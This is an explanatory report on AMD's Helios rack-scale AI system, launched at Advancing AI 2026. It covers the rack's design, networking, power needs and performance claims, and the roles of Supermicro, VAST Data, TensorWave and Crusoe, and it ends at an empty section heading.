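# Partner AI infrastructure on AMD Helios at Advancing AI 2026: Supermicro, VAST Data, TensorWave, Crusoe and the Robotics Partner Network

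## The July 2026 event and the companies involved

Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) is a Californian company that designs processors. Its EPYC data-centre CPUs run ordinary programs, while its Instinct data-centre GPUs do the parallel arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Nvidia is a much larger supplier of GPUs for this purpose. Advancing AI is AMD's annual conference for developers, business customers and resellers. The 2026 edition took place in San Francisco on 22 and 23 July, with an exhibition, a keynote by chief executive Lisa Su and, according to the programme AMD (2026) published the week before, more than 100 sessions.

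The main product launched there was Helios, AMD's first rack-scale system, a cabinet of chips designed, wired together and sold as one computer. A Helios rack holds 72 Instinct MI455X GPUs and 18 sixth-generation EPYC CPUs, code-named Venice. In its launch release, AMD (2026) also presented a GPU card called the MI350P, processors and modules for robots, and the Venice CPUs as a separate product. The new ROCm.ai lets AI coding assistants work with ROCm, AMD's open software for programming its GPUs. AMD also opened a partner network for robotics companies at the event.

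Accounts differ on how far along Helios was at launch. AMD's release described the racks as "now in production". NAND Research's *AMD Launches Helios Rack-Scale Platform, MI400 Series and Strong Partnerships* (2026) described them as already shipping. According to CRN's *AMD Advancing AI 2026* (2026), Su told the keynote audience that shipments were on track to start in the third quarter and would ramp up in the fourth. Su's account is probably the safest, since it is the most cautious and comes from the seller. Meta had begun testing work on Helios racks by then, and OpenAI expected its first racks to go online in the fourth quarter.

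### The four partners

Supermicro (in full, Super Micro Computer) builds servers and complete racks, including the liquid cooling. It designs these systems around other companies' chips, and AMD is only one of its suppliers. SiliconANGLE's *‘Beyond the GPU’ video series* (2026) noted that a month earlier Supermicro had introduced a system design for up to 1,152 Nvidia GPUs. The names of its AMD server families start with H. H15 is the family for Venice, and H14 is the one before it.

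VAST Data sells the VAST AI Operating System, software that stores data and delivers it to the processors. It also includes a database and services for AI programs, and it runs on servers full of solid-state drives. VAST chose Venice CPUs for the next generation of those servers, according to the announcement StorageNewsletter printed as *AMD AAI 2026*.

TensorWave and Crusoe rent out computing power. TensorWave, headquartered in Las Vegas, uses only AMD GPUs. Crusoe buys from more than one chipmaker and also works on energy supply. A session description on BigMarker calls its approach "electron-to-token".

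Both are neoclouds, cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI computing. The older and far larger general cloud companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, are known as hyperscalers. SemiAnalysis' *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* counted Crusoe among the four biggest neoclouds, with CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda Labs. According to the playbook, hyperscalers borrow more cheaply than neoclouds but charge more for GPUs because they are used to high margins.

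Ilya Tabakh, TensorWave's vice president of innovation, also gave a technical reason. In SiliconANGLE's *Full-stack AI competition shifts from components to platforms* (2026), he argued that hyperscalers are generalists with an existing fleet of machines, and that much of their expertise does not carry over to dense halls of tightly connected GPUs. He may be partly right, but this is also TensorWave's sales pitch. AMD lists Microsoft and Oracle as Helios customers, so at least some generalists evidently expect to be able to run these systems.

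### One request through the full stack

"Full stack" means all the layers an AI service needs, from the program on the user's screen down to the power supply. Following a request through the service shows what these layers are. Suppose an employee asks a company's AI assistant to find the supplier contracts that expire this quarter and draft a letter for each.

**Application.** The assistant receives the question, checks which files the employee is allowed to see, and passes the job to an agent, a program in which a language model plans the steps and uses other software to carry them out.

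**CPU.** Before it can write about the contracts, the agent searches a database, opens documents and assembles the text that the model will read. This is ordinary computing, and it runs on CPUs. In the interview *Derek Dicker & Vik Malyala* (2026), Malyala, Supermicro's chief business officer, said it makes commercial sense to keep this work on CPUs because GPUs are the most expensive part of the system and their owners want them busy with work that only GPUs do well. An agent may repeat these steps many times for one question, which is why AMD expects demand for CPUs to grow. SiliconANGLE reported Su's forecast from May that the industry's ratio of 4.5 GPUs to each CPU would move towards one to one. Helios has four GPUs per CPU, so any such shift would have to come mostly from separate CPU servers near the rack.

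The model software includes a serving program, such as the open-source vLLM, which splits the text of a user's request into tokens, the units a language model reads and writes, each about the length of a short word. The program groups the request with those of other users so the GPU can process many at once. Below it, ROCm turns the model's operations into instructions for AMD's chips.

The GPU runs the trained model, which is called inference. It first processes the whole prompt and stores the intermediate results in the key-value (KV) cache. Then it produces the answer one token at a time, reading from the cache at every step. The model and cache are both held in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked right beside the processor so that the GPU doesn't sit idle waiting for data.

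A large model does not fit on one GPU, so it is split across several. These GPUs exchange partial results for every token, so they need very fast links, which form the scale-up network. This network joins 72 GPUs in Helios, up from eight in AMD's previous generation, the Instinct MI355X. A slower scale-out network connects servers or racks into a cluster, and other links bring in data from storage.

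**Storage.** Storage holds the contracts and the model's files. It can also hold KV caches that no longer fit in HBM. *Beyond HBM Limits* (Heilper and Nieh, 2026), VAST's account of its work with AMD, puts a single user's cache at 20 to 50 gigabytes once a conversation reaches about 128,000 tokens. For 300 simultaneous users, that is 6 to 15 terabytes. A system without room for these caches must shorten conversations, serve fewer people or recompute the same text. Moving the caches to storage avoids this, provided the drives and the network can return them quickly enough. John Mao of VAST compared the problem to squeezing a balloon, because relieving a bottleneck in the drives moves it to the network, and vice versa.

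Malyala estimated that a rack with eight to ten MI355X systems needs about 150 kilowatts. An AMD executive told SiliconANGLE (2026) in May that about 70% of enterprise data centres provide 30 kilowatts per rack or less. The MI355X rack therefore needs at least five times the power that most enterprise data centres can supply per rack, and it usually needs liquid cooling instead of air. A firm without that capacity can rebuild its data centre, choose smaller machines or rent computing capacity.

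The partners cover different parts of this path, and AMD's chips run through most of it:

| Layer | Who supplies it |
|---|---|
| Application | The customer, or a software company |
| Model software | AMD (ROCm) and open-source projects; TensorWave adds ScalarLM, its own open-source program for training and serving models |
| CPU and GPU | AMD designs the chips; Supermicro builds servers and racks around them |
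| Network | AMD (network cards); Supermicro installs them; other firms supply switches and network software |
| Storage | VAST (software), on servers from makers such as Supermicro |
| Power and cooling | Supermicro (inside the rack); Crusoe (energy supply and data centre) |
| All of it, for rent | TensorWave and Crusoe |

### How the companies presented

The four partners' joint presentation was a series of filmed interviews called "Beyond the GPU: The Full-Stack Fight for Enterprise AI", not a shared stage appearance at the conference. TheCUBE, the video studio of the technology news company SiliconANGLE Media, released it on 23 July, the day of Su's keynote. Supermicro sponsored the series. SiliconANGLE describes theCUBE as a "paid media partner" in its disclosure and says that sponsors have no editorial control.

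The series page of theCUBE lists three parts and nine guests, with Dave Vellante, a co-founder of SiliconANGLE Media, as host. One discussion covered CPUs and GPUs, one neoclouds and one storage. Three guests are from AMD, three from Supermicro, and one each from VAST, TensorWave and Crusoe. Vellante opened the AMD–Supermicro discussion by thanking AMD for hosting it on its premises.

Two of the partners also spoke to theCUBE at the conference itself, where AMD sponsored the coverage. Malyala's interview appeared on 22 July as SiliconANGLE's *AI infrastructure demand is outrunning even the boldest supply chain strategies* (2026). The interview with TensorWave's chief executive, Darrick Horton, followed on 27 July as SiliconANGLE's *TensorWave targets focused AI cloud strategy to deliver better customer experience* (2026). Supermicro had its own 45-minute session in the programme, and VAST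 showed its joint designs with AMD.

All four companies sponsored the conference. AMD's sponsors' page lists Supermicro and TensorWave at the top, in the "Visionary" tier, followed by Crusoe among the "Innovators" and then VAST in the "Catalyst" tier.

AMD's main launch release names TensorWave as a Helios customer and Supermicro as a maker of Helios systems. It does not mention VAST Data, which has an entry in the list of partner announcements in AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026) and a quotation in AMD's *Advancing AI 2026*, a page of partner statements. Crusoe appears in none of these three sources.

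### What this material can establish

Sponsored interviews and press releases are good evidence of what a company says it sells, what it says it plans, and whom it names as a partner, but weak evidence of how well anything performs. For example, Malyala said that CPUs could address 50 to 80% of the delay in agents' work, and introduced the figure as something he had been reading about. He named no study, and nobody asks for one in the published transcript. The website that hosts the transcript lists the figure in a table of metrics, where it looks like a measurement.

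Written announcements are somewhat better, because their footnotes give conditions. AMD's headline claim is that Helios delivers up to 30% more tokens per dollar than Nvidia's competing rack. The footnote reveals that AMD estimated the throughput and projected the hourly prices, so neither half of the ratio is an observation. VAST reported a ninefold gain in the time a user waits for the first token, from a test in its own laboratory. Its small print states that AMD reviewed the claim but did not independently verify it. NAND Research observed that every headline benchmark of the launch came from AMD's own labs. (NAND discloses that it does business with many technology companies, possibly including some of these.)

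Partners' praise for one another is weak evidence because the companies have financial ties. In VAST Data's *VAST AI Operating System with AMD*, for example, TensorWave co-founder Piotr Tomasik recommends VAST and AMD's joint work, and AMD's investment arm owns shares in TensorWave.

Remarks that don't serve the speaker's interests deserve more weight. Umair Piracha, who runs supply chain and sourcing for Crusoe's cloud, said in a series built around AMD hardware that "the goal isn't to standardize on one piece of technology". Malyala admitted that Supermicro could no longer ship a system within a week or ten days, although investors can also take a shortage as a sign of strong demand.

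Trade reporting helps with names and dates but also needs checking. NAND Research reports that AMD is investing up to $5 billion in Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, while CRN reports that Anthropic is investing the $5 billion in AMD.

### Old and new hardware in the same sentence

Much of what the partners described in July runs on equipment older than Helios. In the interview series, Ted Marena of AMD called the MI355X, in groups of eight, the current state of the art, and said AMD was moving to the MI455X, in groups of 72. The Venice CPUs were not yet generally on sale either. Su expected the large server makers and cloud companies to roll them out in the fourth quarter.

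The announcements often mention both generations together, so readers can easily credit Helios with results from other machines. In the clearest case, VAST's announcement, Heilper and Nieh introduce a collaboration that includes Helios, then a paragraph later report the ninefold gain, which VAST measured on an MI355X. At that point, VAST's Helios work was a reference architecture (a documented design that buyers can follow), which it drew up with AMD and the networking company DriveNets. In the interview series, the server in the storage discussion was Supermicro's H14.

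TensorWave raised $350 million in June 2026 and, in its funding announcement, spoke of bringing MI355X systems to more customers. A month later it announced that it had adopted Helios, but gave no date or number of racks. Supermicro (2026) offered servers for several generations at once and wrote that it "is collaborating with AMD to deliver" its Helios version. AMD's Derek Dicker told Vellante that one new server can replace eight old ones. That figure applies to fifth-generation EPYC CPUs, the generation before Venice, not GPUs.

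Crusoe's AMD cloud service also predates Helios. The company announced it in June 2025, 13 months before the Helios launch, and built it on the MI355X (Crusoe, 2025).

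## The Helios rack: design and performance claims

AMD describes Helios as "a reference design, not a product for sale" on its page for the MI400 series, the GPU family that includes the MI455X. Server makers such as Supermicro, HPE and Lenovo build their own racks from AMD's chips and plans, so details can vary between sellers.

### Trays, chips and frame

A Helios rack has 24 sliding trays. Eighteen are compute trays, each with four MI455X GPUs and one Venice CPU. The other six hold the switches that connect the GPUs. *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026), the most detailed outside account, was written for the research firm SemiAnalysis and describes the switch trays as sitting in the middle of the rack, with nine compute trays above and nine below. This keeps the cables short in both directions. According to a technical blog post by AMD, technicians can pull out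 one tray while the other 23 keep running.

The frame follows Open Rack Wide, a standard that Meta helped develop through the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes open hardware designs. The group's earlier racks were single-width and suited ordinary servers. AMD's *Most Powerful Rack-scale AI Infrastructure* explains that the double-width frame provides more power, liquid cooling and wider trays for large GPU modules. Helios is the first system to use this frame.

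Each MI455X is made of smaller chips. Eight compute chips sit on two larger ones that hold cache and connect to the memory, and two more chips handle traffic to the outside. Twelve stacks of HBM surround them. *AMD's Instinct MI455X* (Cozma, Nockert and Nintonito, 2026) lists 432 GB of memory, 23.3 TB/s of memory bandwidth and a peak of 40.26 petaFLOPS at 4-bit precision. A petaFLOPS is a million billion calculations per second. At 4-bit precision, each number takes half a byte, which saves memory and time but can make a model less accurate.

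AMD's totals for the rack are these figures multiplied by 72:

| | One MI455X | 72 MI455X |
|---|---|---|
| HBM capacity | 432 GB | 31,104 GB, or about 31 TB |
| HBM bandwidth | 23.3 TB/s | 1,678 TB/s, or about 1.7 PB/s |
| Peak 4-bit arithmetic | 40.26 petaFLOPS | 2,899 petaFLOPS, or about 2.9 exaFLOPS |
| Scale-up bandwidth, both directions | 3.6 TB/s | 259 TB/s, which AMD rounds to 260 |
| Scale-out bandwidth, both directions, with three network cards per GPU | 0.6 TB/s | 43 TB/s |

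The arithmetic is right, but the totals are theoretical maximums. The 31 TB of memory is divided among 72 GPUs. Each GPU can read the memory of any other, but at 1.8 TB/s in each direction, about a thirteenth of the speed at which it reads its own. Software therefore has to place data so that each GPU finds most of what it needs in its own memory.

Memory bandwidth is also the finished rack's biggest change from the plan. In 2025 AMD announced 19.6 TB/s per GPU. ServeTheHome puts the increase since then at about 21%, though the per-GPU figures give 19% (the higher number probably comes from dividing the rounded rack totals). AMD also dropped a planned second tier of up to 1 TB of slower, cheaper memory per GPU. Shan and colleagues believe it did so because memory was scarce.

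Not every rack called Helios will match these totals. According to Shan and colleagues, most of Meta's orders are for a custom GPU with half the compute chips and half the memory stacks, intended for recommendation systems. In November AMD added the MI450X, a second GPU option for Helios, with 288 GB of memory and the same compute and bandwidth as the MI455X. Peddie (2026), in *AMD widens MI400 family for Helios*, found no price or availability date for it. A rack of 72 MI450X GPUs would have 20.7 TB of HBM, a third less than the standard version.

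### The scale-up network

Inside the rack, each GPU has 72 lanes that each carry 200 gigabits per second in each direction, for a total of 14.4 terabits per second (1.8 TB/s) each way. Six lanes go to each of the rack's 12 switches, and every switch connects to all 72 GPUs, so data needs to pass through only one switch to get from one GPU to another.

The design also limits the effect of failures. If a switch fails, traffic moves to the other 11, and AMD puts the loss of bandwidth at about 8%, or one twelfth. Losing a whole switch tray cuts bandwidth by about 17%, or one sixth. Operators can also divide a rack into isolated groups of GPUs, called virtual pods, so a GPU fault in one group doesn't stop work in the others.

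These links use UALink, an open standard that lets one accelerator read and write another's memory directly. In Helios, UALink messages travel over Ethernet, the technology that connects most computers in offices and data centres. AMD chose this combination because switches built for UALink were not close enough to market, while Broadcom already sold an Ethernet switch chip, the Tomahawk 6, that was fast enough.

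In *AMD's Helios MI455X AI platform breaks cover, initial systems use UALink-over-Ethernet interconnects*, Shilov (2026) warned in June that Ethernet's downsides could hold back performance. The concern is reasonable because Ethernet was not designed for the tiny, constant exchanges between GPUs that share a model, and a small delay on each exchange adds up. Only measurements on real workloads can show how much this affects performance.

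AMD presents the network as open, so that customers aren't tied to one supplier. Although the standard allows for other suppliers, Shan and colleagues point out that only Broadcom sells a suitable switch for now. The switch chip wasn't designed for a 72-GPU rack, and Helios uses only 432 of its 512 lanes.

They also found that signals from the MI455X fade too much on the copper path to the switches, so a rack needs more than 550 retimers, small chips that clean up a signal and send it on. Retimers add cost, use power and take time to tune when a rack is assembled. In July Shan and colleagues reported that cabling problems were slowing production. Their account relies partly on unnamed supply-chain contacts, but they are hardly hostile to AMD. They write in the same article that the company has "a great chance of success" if it solves this problem and a shortage of GPUs for its own programmers.

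### The scale-out network

Traffic between racks goes through AMD's Pensando Vulcano network cards, which carry 800 gigabits per second each. AMD's specification table lists up to three cards per GPU, and its figure of 43 TB/s for the rack is based on all three. Shan and colleagues expect most customers to install two, which would reduce the rack's total to about 29 TB/s. With two cards, a GPU can exchange data with other GPUs in its rack nine times as fast as with those in other racks.

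Large AI jobs strain a network because they send a few very large streams of data at once. A conventional network assigns each stream to one path, so two streams can congest the same path while others go unused. AMD's Vulcano network card splits each stream into packets and spreads them over all the paths, avoiding congested ones. The packets then arrive out of order, and the card writes them directly into the correct place in GPU memory instead of requesting them again. Nvidia's network cards and switches use a similar method. AMD's version follows the Ultra Ethernet Consortium's specification, which other manufacturers can also use.

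Each card can also split its connection into four, so two cards give a GPU eight links, each into a separate network. Shan and colleagues calculate that this arrangement could connect about 131,000 GPUs with only two layers of switches, although it would need 6,144 switches.

### Power and cooling

A Helios rack needs roughly 245 kilowatts at full load. According to ServeTheHome, its cooling system can remove that much heat with 385 litres of coolant per minute, and nearly all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat. The GPUs use most of the power. A July data sheet from AMD (2026) gives a maximum of 2,500 watts for each MI455X, or 180 kilowatts for all 72.

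The true maximum may be somewhat higher. AMD estimates that the liquid captures about 89% of the rack's heat and the rest goes into the room. If the 245 kilowatts are only the liquid's share, the whole rack produces about 275 kilowatts.

Either way, this is at least eight times the 30-kilowatt limit per rack in most enterprise data centres. The rack also still needs strong air conditioning, because the liquid cooling leaves some 27 to 30 kilowatts of heat in the air, about as much as a full rack produces in such a building. The rack distributes power at 50 volts, so 245 kilowatts requires a current of almost 5,000 amperes. Helios carries it on a solid, liquid-cooled metal bar.

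### What 72 linked GPUs make possible

A model with three trillion parameters, or learned numbers, needs 3 TB of memory at 8-bit precision, because each parameter takes one byte. A server with eight MI355X GPUs has 8 × 288 GB, or 2.3 TB, so the model does not fit.

The company could spread it over two servers, but the two halves would have to exchange data over the scale-out network at every step. An MI355X can exchange about 1.07 TB/s with the other GPUs in its server, counting both directions, but only 0.1 TB/s through a 400-gigabit network card, so the GPUs would spend much of their time waiting for data.

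In Helios, the same model takes up about a tenth of the memory, and all 72 GPUs can work on it over the fast links. That leaves about 28 TB for KV caches, enough for roughly 560 to 1,400 long conversations at once, based on VAST's estimate of 20 to 50 GB each. Some models use far less. Shan and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses 290 MB for 8,192 tokens, which works out to about 4.5 GB for a 128,000-token conversation.

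The company could also compress the model to 4-bit precision, shrinking it to 1.5 TB. It would then fit in the old server with 0.8 TB to spare. Linking more GPUs would still help, because separate servers each need their own copy of the model. Nine eight-GPU servers have 20.7 TB in total, and nine copies would take 13.5 TB, leaving 7.2 TB for caches. If the same 72 GPUs were linked and shared one copy, 19.2 TB would be left.

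Helios's higher memory bandwidth also makes it faster, because to produce each token, the GPUs must read the parameters it uses from memory. If a model used all 3 TB for every token, two MI355X servers with a combined 128 TB/s would need at least 23 milliseconds for each pass. Helios, with 1,678 TB/s, would lower that minimum to under 2 milliseconds. Real systems are slower because the GPUs must also exchange their results.

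Most of the largest models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of several hundred blocks of parameters, called "experts". DeepSeek-R1 has 256 experts in each of its expert layers. Each GPU has to store 32 of them per layer when the model is spread over eight GPUs, but only four when it is spread over 64, which frees memory for caches and lets each expert handle tokens from many more users at a time. Spreading the experts also creates heavy traffic between GPUs, since tokens must travel to the GPUs that hold their experts and back at each layer. Nvidia has reported up to 2.28 times the output per GPU from spreading experts more widely on one of its 72-GPU racks.

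AMD had not yet made this technique available on its new hardware in July. Shan and colleagues reviewed the open-source software for the MI455X and found it could run models on a single tray or server but could not yet spread experts over the rack. Some of the missing pieces already existed for older AMD GPUs. A customer who relied on the public software at launch would have missed one of the main benefits of a 72-GPU system.

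### Helios and Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72

Nvidia's competing rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, also connects 72 GPUs, so a percentage difference between the two companies' GPUs should hold for their racks.

| Per GPU | AMD MI455X | Nvidia Rubin | AMD compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM capacity | 432 GB | 288 GB | 50% more |
| HBM bandwidth | 23.3 TB/s | 22 TB/s | 6% more |
| Scale-up bandwidth, both directions | 3.6 TB/s | 3.6 TB/s | Equal |
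| Scale-out bandwidth, each direction | 1.6 or 2.4 terabits/s | 1.6 terabits/s | Equal, or 50% more |
| Peak 4-bit arithmetic | 40 petaFLOPS | 35 or 50 petaFLOPS | 15% more, or 20% less |

Memory capacity is AMD's clearest advantage, and it should matter most for very large models, long conversations and many simultaneous users. A buyer who chooses the MI450X gives up that advantage. AMD's bandwidth lead is much smaller, even though the MI455X has 12 memory stacks to Rubin's eight. Shan and colleagues explain that Nvidia responded to AMD's plans by asking its suppliers for memory that runs about 40% faster on each connection.

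Helios's scale-out advantage depends on its third network card. In its launch post, AMD (2026) claimed 50% more scale-out bandwidth than Nvidia, which is exactly the ratio of three cards to two. Shan and colleagues expect the two-card version to dominate, and that version has the same scale-out bandwidth as Nvidia's rack.

Peak arithmetic speed is harder to compare because there are two figures for Nvidia's Rubin chip. AMD claims a 15% lead, which implies about 35 petaFLOPS for Rubin. AMD's footnote specifies "dense" arithmetic, in which the chip carries out every multiplication. The comparison table in xpu.pub's *Ain't Too Proud* lists 50 petaFLOPS for Rubin, which would put AMD 20% behind. The higher figure probably includes gains from techniques that let the chip skip or compress part of the work.

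This may also explain why the press article *AMD's Helios beats Nvidia on memory at rack level and on compute* (Amir, 2026) concludes that AMD leads in compute only per GPU. Both racks have 72 GPUs, so the ranking cannot change between chip and rack unless the two comparisons use different figures for Nvidia.

Nvidia has an advantage in integration. It designs its own scale-up switch, sized for 72 GPUs so no lanes are wasted, and its signals cross the rack without retimers. Its newest compute trays are also easier to assemble because they don't have the internal cables that Helios still uses.

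### Up to 30% more tokens per dollar

AMD's headline tokens-per-dollar claim combines estimated throughput with projected hourly prices. The metric divides the number of tokens a GPU produces in an hour by the price of that hour, so a lead can come from higher throughput, a lower price or both.

According to the footnote to AMD's launch post, AMD based the claim on one model, Kimi K2 Thinking, with 32,000 input tokens and 8,000 output tokens per request, and combined its estimates for users served at low, medium and high speeds. For the related claim that Helios has the highest throughput at all three speeds, AMD compared its own modelled figures with Nvidia's modelled figures.

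Nearly half of the 30% lead appears to come from price. TechFinitive reports that AMD claimed in its keynote that each GPU produces up to 15% more tokens per second. If both claims refer to the same conditions, AMD must have assumed that an hour on the Nvidia GPU costs about 13% more (1.30 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 1.13).

Suppose, with made-up prices, that an MI455X rents for $5.00 an hour and a Rubin GPU for $5.65. If the AMD chip is 15% faster, it produces 30% more tokens per dollar. If the Nvidia price then fell 23%, to $4.35, both chips would produce the same number of tokens per dollar. The 23% figure follows from the 30% lead, because 1 ÷ 1.3 is about 0.77, and doesn't depend on the prices in the example. The lead would also disappear if Helios turned out to be 23% slower than AMD estimated.

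A 23% difference is plausible for a forecast of rental prices on two products that had barely reached the market. Different kinds of cloud company already charge different prices for the same GPU, and long contracts usually cost less per hour than short ones. The claim also covers only one model and one mix of input and output, so a customer who sends short questions or runs a model that needs less memory could get quite a different ratio.

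The claim could still be true. The hardware figures make a modest advantage plausible, especially where the extra memory is useful. But a buyer can't assume that every deployment will see a 30% advantage. A useful comparison would use actual price quotes for both systems and test the buyer's own model on each.

### 34 times the MI355X

In its main launch release, AMD said that the MI455X delivers 34 times the token throughput of the MI355X. This claim is better supported than the 30% claim because its footnote mentions measurements as well as calculations. AMD used DeepSeek V4 Flash at 4-bit precision and compared the chips at several service speeds.

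The release states the figure without "up to", but it is the top of a range. xpu.pub gives the improvement as 4 to 34 times, with the largest gains where each user receives tokens very quickly.

The chip's specifications fit the lower end much better. The MI455X has about four times the peak 4-bit arithmetic of the MI355X, 2.9 times the memory bandwidth and 3.4 times the scale-up bandwidth. A factor of 34 can arise when the older system is close to its limit. To give each user faster answers, a GPU has to serve fewer users at once, and its total output falls. In a hypothetical case, the old chip produces 1,000 tokens per second at a relaxed pace and the new one produces 4,000. At a very fast pace, the old chip might produce only 30 in total and the new one 1,020. The ratio is then 34, mostly because the old chip's output has fallen so far.

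The gain per dollar is smaller still. xpu.pub puts the largest reduction in cost per token at 18-fold. If that reduction occurs at the same point as the 34-fold speedup, an hour on the new chip must cost about 1.9 times as much as an hour on the old one. A customer at the lower end of the range, who gets four times the speed at 1.9 times the price, would then get about 2.1 times as many tokens per dollar. That advantage would disappear if MI355X rents fell by slightly more than half, whereas at the top end they would have to fall by 94%. The upgrade is therefore most attractive for services that need very fast answers, such as coding agents that work through many steps while a person waits.

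The result also depends on how well the older chip's software was tuned. In June AMD (2026) reported that programmers had made the MI355X more than 100 times faster on the larger DeepSeek V4 Pro in less than a month, without changing the hardware. Almost any new chip would look far faster than an MI355X running an early version of that software. AMD was presumably using a well-tuned version by July, but the footnote does not specify the software on either side of the comparison.

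### Independent tests since July

No independent benchmark of the MI455X or of a complete Helios rack appears to have been published by early December 2026. Two public benchmarks that already include AMD's older chips are the obvious places to look for results.

MLPerf is a set of tests run by the industry group MLCommons, in which companies submit results under common rules and can examine one another's entries. Its September round of inference tests included Vera Rubin for the first time. *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (Schilling, 2026) reported that AMD took part with the MI355X, in a system of up to 512 GPUs. In August SemiAnalysis released a benchmark that replays long sessions of AI coding agents, which should suit Helios well. The hardware listed for it in *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) was Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 and B200 and AMD's MI355.

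In November, AMD published its own measurement from an October test, in which the MI455X produced 21,333 tokens per second per GPU on DeepSeek-R1. AMD followed MLPerf's "Offline" setup, in which all requests are available from the start and only total output counts. It claimed up to 30% more throughput than Nvidia's official Vera Rubin result, which implies about 16,400 tokens per second per Nvidia GPU.

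This test is better evidence than the July estimates because AMD ran the hardware and compared the result with a published one. But Peddie notes that AMD ran the test itself and did not submit it to MLPerf, so competitors could not check the settings. The Offline setup also does not measure how long each user waits, which matters a lot for chatbots and agents.

AMD claimed in November that Helios has up to 20% more memory bandwidth than the Nvidia system it referred to, after claiming 6% in July. The MI455X figure was 23.3 TB/s both times. A 20% lead would put the Nvidia GPU at about 19.4 TB/s instead of 22, so AMD may have compared Helios with a version of Vera Rubin that has slower memory. If so, some of the 30% may reflect that configuration.

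The July claim of 30% is about tokens per dollar on Kimi K2 Thinking and includes projected prices. The November claim of 30% is about speed alone, on a different model and with no limit on waiting time, so it does not confirm the July figure. Supermicro began shipping Helios systems in early November, according to Peddie, so customers and outside testers can now run their own comparisons.

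## Supermicro: servers, racks and supply

Supermicro buys chips from AMD and sells finished machines. It designs the circuit boards, which feed power to the chips and carry signals between processors, memory and network cards. It also designs the chassis, with fans that blow air over the boards or pipes that bring liquid to the hottest parts. In the factory, workers mount the servers in a rack, connect the cables and coolant hoses, and test the rack before shipping it. Supermicro's engineers can install the rack at the customer's site and replace parts that fail.

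AMD has already fixed the main layout of Helios, which leaves rack builders less to design, and HPE and Lenovo can build from the same plans. On Supermicro's August earnings call, an analyst raised the same problem about Nvidia's racks. Charles Liang, Supermicro's founder and chief executive, replied that the company still adds earlier availability, production quality and help with running the data centre, according to the transcript published by Forecaster. If he is right, builders of Helios will compete mostly on delivery and service.

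### Selling a data centre in modules

Supermicro sells modules that it has tested together, an approach it calls Data Center Building Block Solutions (DCBBS). A customer can order one server, a full rack or most of the equipment for a data centre. Liang's list of modules includes servers, storage, network switches, coolant pumps, rack doors that cool the air, water towers, management software and maintenance.

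Supermicro's modules leave the customer with fewer combinations to check. A firm that buys racks from one company and cooling from another must check for itself that the pumps can handle the heat and that the hoses fit, and if something leaks, each supplier can blame the other. Many of the modules also fit several product lines or generations, so Supermicro is left with fewer unsaleable parts when the chip changes.

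Liang said DCBBS lets customers build AI data centres "in quarters rather than years", but gave no example on the call. Some customers had just delayed deliveries because they were short of power, cooling or networking. Supermicro can sell them cooling and switches, but not a grid connection. According to AlphaSense's *Super Micro Computer Inc Earnings*, a summary of the November call, management said land, power and buildings were limiting AI construction across the industry.

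### Supermicro's Helios rack

Supermicro (2026) announced its version of Helios on 1 June and displayed it at Computex, the computer trade fair in Taipei. It described itself as one of the first companies to work with AMD to bring the rack to market. The July announcement offered the rack again, without a delivery date.

Supermicro has the factories to build such racks in quantity. In August Liang said it was on track to make more than 6,000 racks a month, over 3,000 of them liquid-cooled, and that most of its liquid-cooling lines could handle 250-kilowatt racks. A Helios rack uses roughly 245 kilowatts. By November, Supermicro's target for December was more than 8,000 racks a month, including over 4,000 with liquid cooling. These totals cover racks with any company's chips, so they don't show how many Helios systems Supermicro will build.

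The evidence that Supermicro has shipped any Helios racks is fairly weak. Peddie reported that deliveries began in early November. According to AlphaSense's summary of the 3 November earnings call, Supermicro said it was among the first to ship Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, but mentioned Helios only among the platforms it was "advancing". Eight days later, Supermicro (2026) announced that it was shipping its Venice servers, a separate product line. Peddie may well be right, since the call took place at the very start of the month and a summary can leave things out. The first racks have probably reached customers, but there is no good evidence yet of deliveries in volume.

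### Venice and the H15 servers

Supermicro's H15 servers use Venice, the same CPU as Helios. Venice has up to 256 cores, each of which can switch between two threads, or streams of instructions, for a total of up to 512 threads. The 256-core version uses AMD's larger socket, SP7. StorageReview's *Giga Computing Debuts Its First EPYC 9006 Servers* describes a second socket, SP8, for databases, virtual machines and other work where saving power matters more.

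Supermicro (2026) advertises 1.7 times the performance of the previous generation for AMD's Venice processor. The figure comes from AMD's published results on SPECint Rate 2017, a standard test of how much work a processor completes when it runs many copies of ordinary programs at once. Venice has 33% more cores, so if AMD compared the largest chip of each generation, each core does about 28% more work (1.7 ÷ 1.33 ≈ 1.28).

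Other changes may matter more for AI. Memory bandwidth is 2.6 times as high, so each core gets nearly twice as much. The links to GPUs, network cards and solid-state drives are twice as fast because Venice uses the sixth generation of PCIe, the standard connection for such devices. A program that mostly moves data could therefore gain more than 1.7-fold, while one that mostly waits for replies from a website could gain almost nothing.

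Supermicro sells the chip in several forms:

| H15 family | Form | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Hyper | Two CPUs, built for the fastest and hottest models | Business software, inference, virtual machines |
| CloudDC | One or two CPUs, on an open standard | Cloud data centres |
| GrandTwin | Four small servers in one chassis | Storage and cloud services |
| FlexTwin | Two liquid-cooled servers in one very flat chassis | As much computing as possible per rack |
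| SuperBlade | Many thin servers that share a chassis and a built-in switch | Scientific computing, agents |
| Petascale | One or two rack units full of solid-state drives | Storage |

The FlexTwin is the basis of what Supermicro called the densest rack of these CPUs, which it planned to show at AMD's July event. The rack holds 168 CPUs, and 168 × 256 = 43,008 cores. Each chassis contains two servers with two CPUs each, so the rack needs 42 of them. They take up nearly all of a rack with 48 units of height and leave little space for switches and power equipment. (A Supermicro product page gives 430,008 cores, which must be a misprint.)

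AMD has since announced its own CPU rack, Helion. Killian (2026), in *AMD Unveils Helion Racks With 32,768 Zen 6 EPYC Cores*, reported in October that customers can install it alone or alongside Helios. Helion's 32,768 cores correspond to 128 of the largest Venice chips, and Supermicro's rack has 31% more cores.

To match Lisa Su's forecast of one CPU for every GPU, a data centre would need about one of Supermicro's dense CPU racks for every three Helios racks. Three Helios racks contain 216 GPUs and 54 CPUs, and adding one dense rack would bring the number of CPUs to 222.

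### Whether agents need more CPUs

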